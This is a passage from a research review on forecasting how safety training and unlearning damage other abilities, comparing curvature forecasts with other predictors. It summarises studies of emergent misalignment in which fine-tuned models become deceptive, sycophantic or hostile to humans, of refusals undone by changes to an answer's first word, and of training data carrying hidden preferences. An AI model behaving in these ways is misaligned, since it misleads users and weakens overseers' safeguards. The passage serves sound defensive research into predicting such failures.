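Defining a side effect is harder in unlearning than in other safety training. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data would lack any ability that depended on that data. By that standard, some lost biology knowledge could be a correct result of removing data about pathogens. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts only damage that such retraining would have avoided, and finds it concentrated on examples that the model represents similarly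 to the forgotten ones. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that this damage may affect too few examples to show up in average accuracy.

Three related studies use gradients or curvature, but none forecasts the damage from an unconstrained run. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) applies a first-order projection like OGPSA's, including to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and reports stronger forgetting with less damage. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) uses Fisher information to examine models after unlearning. Batra and colleagues use Fisher matrices to choose what an unlearning update should change.

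### An experiment that would test the forecast

Researchers already have most of what they need to test whether curvature can forecast the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues' ordinary training runs would be a good starting point because the resulting loss of an ability ranges from almost none to most of it. The test should start with the supervised stage, since in reinforcement learning the training data depend on the model's own answers, which change as it trains.

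1. Collect reference data for about 100 narrow subjects, like those Harmon and colleagues used. With only nine benchmarks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 independent subjects, about 0.2 is enough.
2. Predict the update from the safety data and the training settings, without running the training.
3. Compute gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀGΔ for each subject, where g is now the gradient of that subject's reference loss, and publish the results before training starts.
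4. Train the model with several random seeds. Measure the rise in each reference loss, along with the questions lost and gained.
5. Repeat the calculation with the actual updates.

If the forecasts failed but the calculation in the last step succeeded, the error would be in predicting the update. If both failed, the error would be in the quadratic approximation or the estimate of the matrix. Comparing the measured losses with the questions the model no longer answers correctly would separately test whether the reference data represent the abilities. The forecast should also be compared with simpler predictors: the distance between texts, the gradient term alone and a short probe run.

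Huang and colleagues' datasets offer a harder test. A good forecast should use only the starting model and the data to predict that DirectRefusal will reduce s1.1's reasoning ability far more than SafeChain will, and that SafeChain will barely affect DeepSeek.

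## Changes in behavior that the loss does not show

Even a perfect forecast of a reference loss can mislead a developer in two ways that better curvature estimates can't fix. The loss is an average over many tokens, while a behavior may depend on only one or two of them. The forecast also covers only the behaviors for which the developer thought to collect data.

### Equal losses, different answers

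Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in 100-token answers and gives the first word of each refusal a probability of 0.99. Two different updates each raise the average loss on these refusals by 0.046 per token.

| | Change spread over all tokens | Change in the first word only |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss on the first word | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| Rise in loss on each later token | 0.046 | 0 |
| Average rise per token | 0.046 | 0.046 |
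| Probability of the first word afterwards | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The model still begins almost every answer with a refusal when the change is spread out, but almost never does when the change is in the first word. In that second case, it answers harmful requests if its other likely openings are compliant. The loss on the later tokens stays the same because the standard loss is computed on them as continuations of a refusal, even though the model no longer starts one.

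Real models may be vulnerable in this way. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) cites evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A developer could respond by computing the reference loss on the first word alone, but that loss can also rise without any change in behavior. If the model switches from "Sorry" to "Unfortunately", the loss on the old refusals rises even though the model refuses as often as before.

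A very small change in loss can flip a model's answer when the top two answers have nearly equal scores. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, fine-tuned the language model FLAN-T5 to correct its answer to a question about research methods. The corrected model then wrongly judged that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. The score of "duplicates" had gone from 0.07 above the score of "not" to 0.07 below it. If these were the only two possible answers, the loss on this example rose by just 0.07. The same rise would not have changed a confident answer, so predicting accuracy requires knowing how close each answer is to flipping.

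In emergent misalignment too, a shift in the likelihood of fixed answers did not reliably indicate how often the models misbehaved. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data. Fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one on at least 49 of 50 fixed pairs of answers. The researchers had selected these pairs from the medical model's outputs, which partly explains why the shift was nearly universal. When the models wrote their own answers to 168 prompts, only 27% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. On ten further pairs, the average shift was almost identical in all three models, though the financial model misbehaved noticeably more often than the others.

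### One misalignment score, many profiles

Most studies of emergent misalignment ask a model a few open-ended questions and report a single rate, the share of answers that an AI judge labels misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much this rate leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They then scored the 104 resulting models on the usual eight questions from Betley and colleagues and on a new benchmark of 3,202 items covering eight behaviors: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, hostility to humans, and help with weapons of mass destruction.

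They express each change as a share of the room the behavior had to get worse,

(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after. They also exclude test items from the subject area of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it.

Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on the usual questions across the eight models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on a set of flawed math answers also gave a score of 0.00, but it shifted deception by 0.31. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the usual questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The rate on the usual questions did track the average shift over all eight behaviors well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, so it is a fair measure of how much a model has changed but a poor guide to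 which behaviors changed.

The deception figures need some care because the models already had rates of 46% to 70% before fine-tuning. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.31 would mean a rise of about 12 percentage points. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

A developer who built reference data from the eight usual questions would miss the same changes, however accurate the curvature. Using refusals as reference data would work no better. Rao and colleagues saw little sign of emergent misalignment on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, because their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled harmful requests much as before. Separate reference data for each of the eight behaviors would help, but only with those eight. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that researchers nearly always measure forgetting on a restricted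 set of inputs, and that test scores capture only part of the change even on those inputs.

The cause of a rise in loss can also be unclear. The reference loss goes up whether a model has become deceptive or started to ramble, because both changes lower the probability it assigns to good answers. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight of Domingues and colleagues' models, by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B.

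A developer also can't rely on model size to tell which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67, but Domingues and colleagues, who used more datasets, found no clear relation to size. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares a model's internal features before and after training to look for side effects that nobody has listed. This method doesn't need the training data, but it needs the finished model.

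### Predictors that learn from earlier runs

Several groups have tried to predict side effects without curvature. Some collect many training runs, record what each one damaged, and look for statistical patterns.

Jin and Ren did this for single corrections like the one about research methods. They trained a classifier to predict whether learning one example would make the model fail on an old one it had answered correctly, using internal representations of both examples. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that happen with the share of actual failures that the classifier predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100. When a correction could change all the weights, the classifier scored 67.2 for BART0 and 51.5 for FLAN-T5. A much simpler rule, which ignored the correction and predicted failure for examples that had often failed before, scored 55.8 and 48.4,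 so some answers are evidently fragile whatever the model learns next.

They also tried a first-order formula related to the linearized model. It was suited to training only the output layer, where it scored 68.4 on FLAN-T5. It scored 12.7 when all the weights could change.

In a follow-up, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied whole tasks instead of single corrections. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured the rise in loss on about 142,000 documents of the kind used in its pretraining. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document. If every task raised the loss on the same documents in the same proportions, each entry would equal a number for the task multiplied by a number for the document. A single pattern of this kind explained more than half of the variation, and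 a sum of three explained about 70%. The patterns were more complex in newer and more capable models.

This regularity lets them predict forgetting from a small sample. After fine-tuning on a new task, they test the model on only 30 old examples and use the known patterns to predict the results on the rest. Their predictions of which answers an instruction-trained OLMo would lose scored an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler method that adds an effect for the task to an effect for the example scored 55.8, so most of the success again comes from knowing which examples are fragile. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, the best score was 44.1. The method also needs a model that has been at least partly fine-tuned on the new task.

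For OLMo-1B, they also computed the gradient term used in curvature forecasts, gᵀΔ, by multiplying each document's gradient by the actual weight change. Its correlation with the measured rise in loss was −0.003. The product of the old and new gradients had a correlation of only 0.061. They didn't test the curvature term.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports a much stronger link between gradients and forgetting. It took the MMLU questions whose gradients conflicted with training and split them into thirds by the strength of the conflict. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the strongest third contained 137 forgotten questions and the weakest third contained 4. That study counted lost answers, whereas Jin and Ren's correlations were for changes in loss on whole documents. A large gradient can also mean that the model was unsure of the answer, and unsure answers change easily.

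Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked why a misaligned model's answers are much less aligned on some questions than on others. They recorded the original model's activations on each question before fine-tuning, reduced them to 150 numbers, and fitted a regression that used these numbers to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The activations come from before fine-tuning, but fitting the regression requires scores from a model that is already misaligned. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the questions alone can't fully explain the scores, because if they did, every fine-tuning dataset would produce the same scores.

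The clearest example of a forecast made before training comes from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy or deception, became significantly more common. Their forecaster combines four signals:

- how coherently the training data pushes toward the failure in question, as judged by an AI system that reads the data
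- the strongest such push toward any of the failures
- how often that failure appeared in earlier runs
- how often the target model already shows it

They tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning that it had an 80% chance of giving a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure appeared than to one where it didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leading AI models, asked directly for a forecast, scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

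The probabilities are less impressive than the ranking. Their average squared error was 0.134, while always predicting 22%, roughly the share of cases in which a failure appeared, would give about 0.17. The forecast also doesn't say how large the change will be. The researchers counted failures with multiple-choice questions, so the measure can again differ from the model's behavior. Removing the training examples that the forecaster flagged usually reduced misalignment on those questions, but it was unclear whether this helped in open-ended conversations.

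### Predictors that match data to a behavior

Other methods compare the training data with a representation of the behavior itself. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. One finds a direction by comparing the model's activations when its answers show the trait with its activations when they don't. One can then run the planned training data through the starting model and measure how far the activations lie along that direction. If they lie unusually far along the sycophancy direction, training on the data should make the model more sycophantic.

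This works before training, provided that the direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it can, since directions taken from early in pretraining could still steer the same trait in the final model after instruction training. But a direction can capture less than its name suggests. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), the sycophancy direction barely separated advice that centered on pushing back from advice with no pushback (AUROC 0.57).

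Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use activations to simulate the result of training. They average the starting model's activations over the training data, add a multiple of that average to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and measure how the answers change. They tried this on data that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each item as its favorite animal, leader or place.

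| Item | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The predictions had the right direction in three of four cases, but the one for Reagan missed almost the whole effect. The New York City case collapsed even after training on ordinary data, so something other than the hidden preference caused it. Wang and colleagues also picked the best result over a range of strengths, which a real forecaster may not be able to do. The simulation took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

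Gradients are a third way to match data to behavior. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used them to look for the link between insecure code and the unrelated harmful answers that training on it causes. The study compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of harmful answers from models already misaligned by insecure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matched the harmful answers better 60% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Mistral.

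That test used the misaligned models, so it could only come after training. A practical version needs only a ready-made set of unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues used such a set to filter Tulu 3, a large instruction dataset, removing the 20% of examples whose gradients most closely matched those of the unsafe answers. Training on the remaining examples reduced the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%.

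They dropped the curvature correction from the method they started from, reasoning that they only needed to rank examples, not predict how much the loss would change.

### Divergence on the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a predictor of forgetting that uses no data about the old behavior. They measured the KL divergence between a model's answers before and after fine-tuning, on the new task only. In one experiment, they trained a small network to recognize clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on digits alone. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. In Qwen 2.5 3B, trained on math, science or tool use, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

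It also accounted for why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning kept the model closer to its original answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the small network's original answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

Later results are more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderately positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Each comparison included six results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between the two for models trained by evolutionary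 search and none for models trained with a common form of reinforcement learning.

Measuring the divergence requires the finished model, but a related quantity can be computed before training. *MixSD* computes the starting model's average loss on the planned training answers, on the theory that unlikely answers cause more harmful updates. Teaching Qwen3-8B a set of invented facts in fixed wording cut its average score on five general benchmarks from 72.2 to 46.1. When the researchers built the answers from text the model had generated itself, the average was 72.4 and the model still recalled 97% of the facts. Both the divergence and this loss are single numbers for a whole run, so neither can be used to tell whether math or refusals will degrade more.

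### Warning signs that did not hold up

Earlier researchers had reported that emergent misalignment begins with an abrupt change inside the model, visible as a spike in the size of the gradient and a sharp turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. If this sign were reliable, a developer could use it to stop a run in time. Rao and colleagues looked for it by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also switched the order, starting with safe advice instead.

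They reproduced the misalignment but not the accompanying signs. The gradient showed no clear spike apart from one that they consider spurious. The LoRA weights turned sharply around step 200 of the first phase but not in the second phase, even though misaligned answers dropped steeply in that phase within about 40 examples of safe advice.

That rapid recovery was misleading. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the effect disappeared. A predictor fitted to the original runs might have learned to detect long answers. The study covers one base model and mainly one dataset, so it shows that these signs are unreliable but doesn't rule out other internal signs.

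### What curvature could add

The predictors differ in what they require and in what their accuracy figures measure, so the last column of the table doesn't rank them.

| Predictor | What it needs besides the starting model and new data | Works before training | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between examples (Jin and Ren) | results of earlier corrections | yes | F1 of 51.5 and 67.2 |
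| Patterns of forgetting (Jin and Ren) | results of earlier runs, 30 results from the new one | no | F1 of 58.2 |
| Activations on test questions (Zhang and colleagues) | alignment scores from the fine-tuned model | no | explains 20% to 50% of variation |
| AI reading of the data (Chen, Lee and colleagues) | results of earlier runs | yes | AUROC of 0.80 |
| Persona vectors | answers with and without the trait | yes | AUROC of 0.57 for recognizing pushback, not for forecasting |
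| Simulated training (Wang and colleagues) | test questions | yes | right direction in 3 of 4 cases |
| Gradient matching (Reddy and colleagues) | harmful answers from the misaligned model | no | AUROC of 0.60 and 0.87 |
| Divergence on the new task (Shenfeld and colleagues) | the finished model | no | explains 96% and 71% of variation |

None of these studies compares its predictor, on the same runs, with a curvature forecast made before training. Shenfeld and colleagues come closest. In their small network, they also measured the weight change after training, scaling each weight's movement by the Fisher matrix for the old task. This measure explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for divergence, and no more than a measure of the weight change that did not use curvature.

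That result is evidence against curvature, but the test was narrow. Scaling each weight separately ignores the interactions between weights, and training the network until it had fully learned the task may have moved it beyond the region where a quadratic approximation holds. The winning predictor is also related to curvature. For a short update, the divergence on the new task is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, with F computed from the new task's data. The comparison therefore suggests that measuring the actual change in a model's answers works better than approximating it from the weights, but that change can be measured only after the model has been fine-tuned.

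Curvature could still offer two advantages over the alternatives. It could estimate how large the damage will be, whereas gradient matching gives only a ranking, the AI reader gives only a probability, and the simulated training was wrong about Reagan by 76 percentage points. It also covers more behaviors, because a developer with sample data for a behavior can compute a quadratic forecast for it without a library of earlier runs in which that behavior broke.

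The size would be measured as a rise in loss, so it could still miss changes in behavior. A developer could reduce this problem by forecasting the quantity that determines the behavior. For refusals, this might be the lead in score that the best refusing opening has over the best compliant one. The same expansion applies, with the gradient and Hessian of the lead in place of those of the loss, and the forecast is a flip from refusal to compliance if the predicted drop in the lead exceeds its current value. Because the lead is linear in the scores, its Gauss-Newton matrix is zero, so the developer would have to compute a Hessian-vector product for each request.
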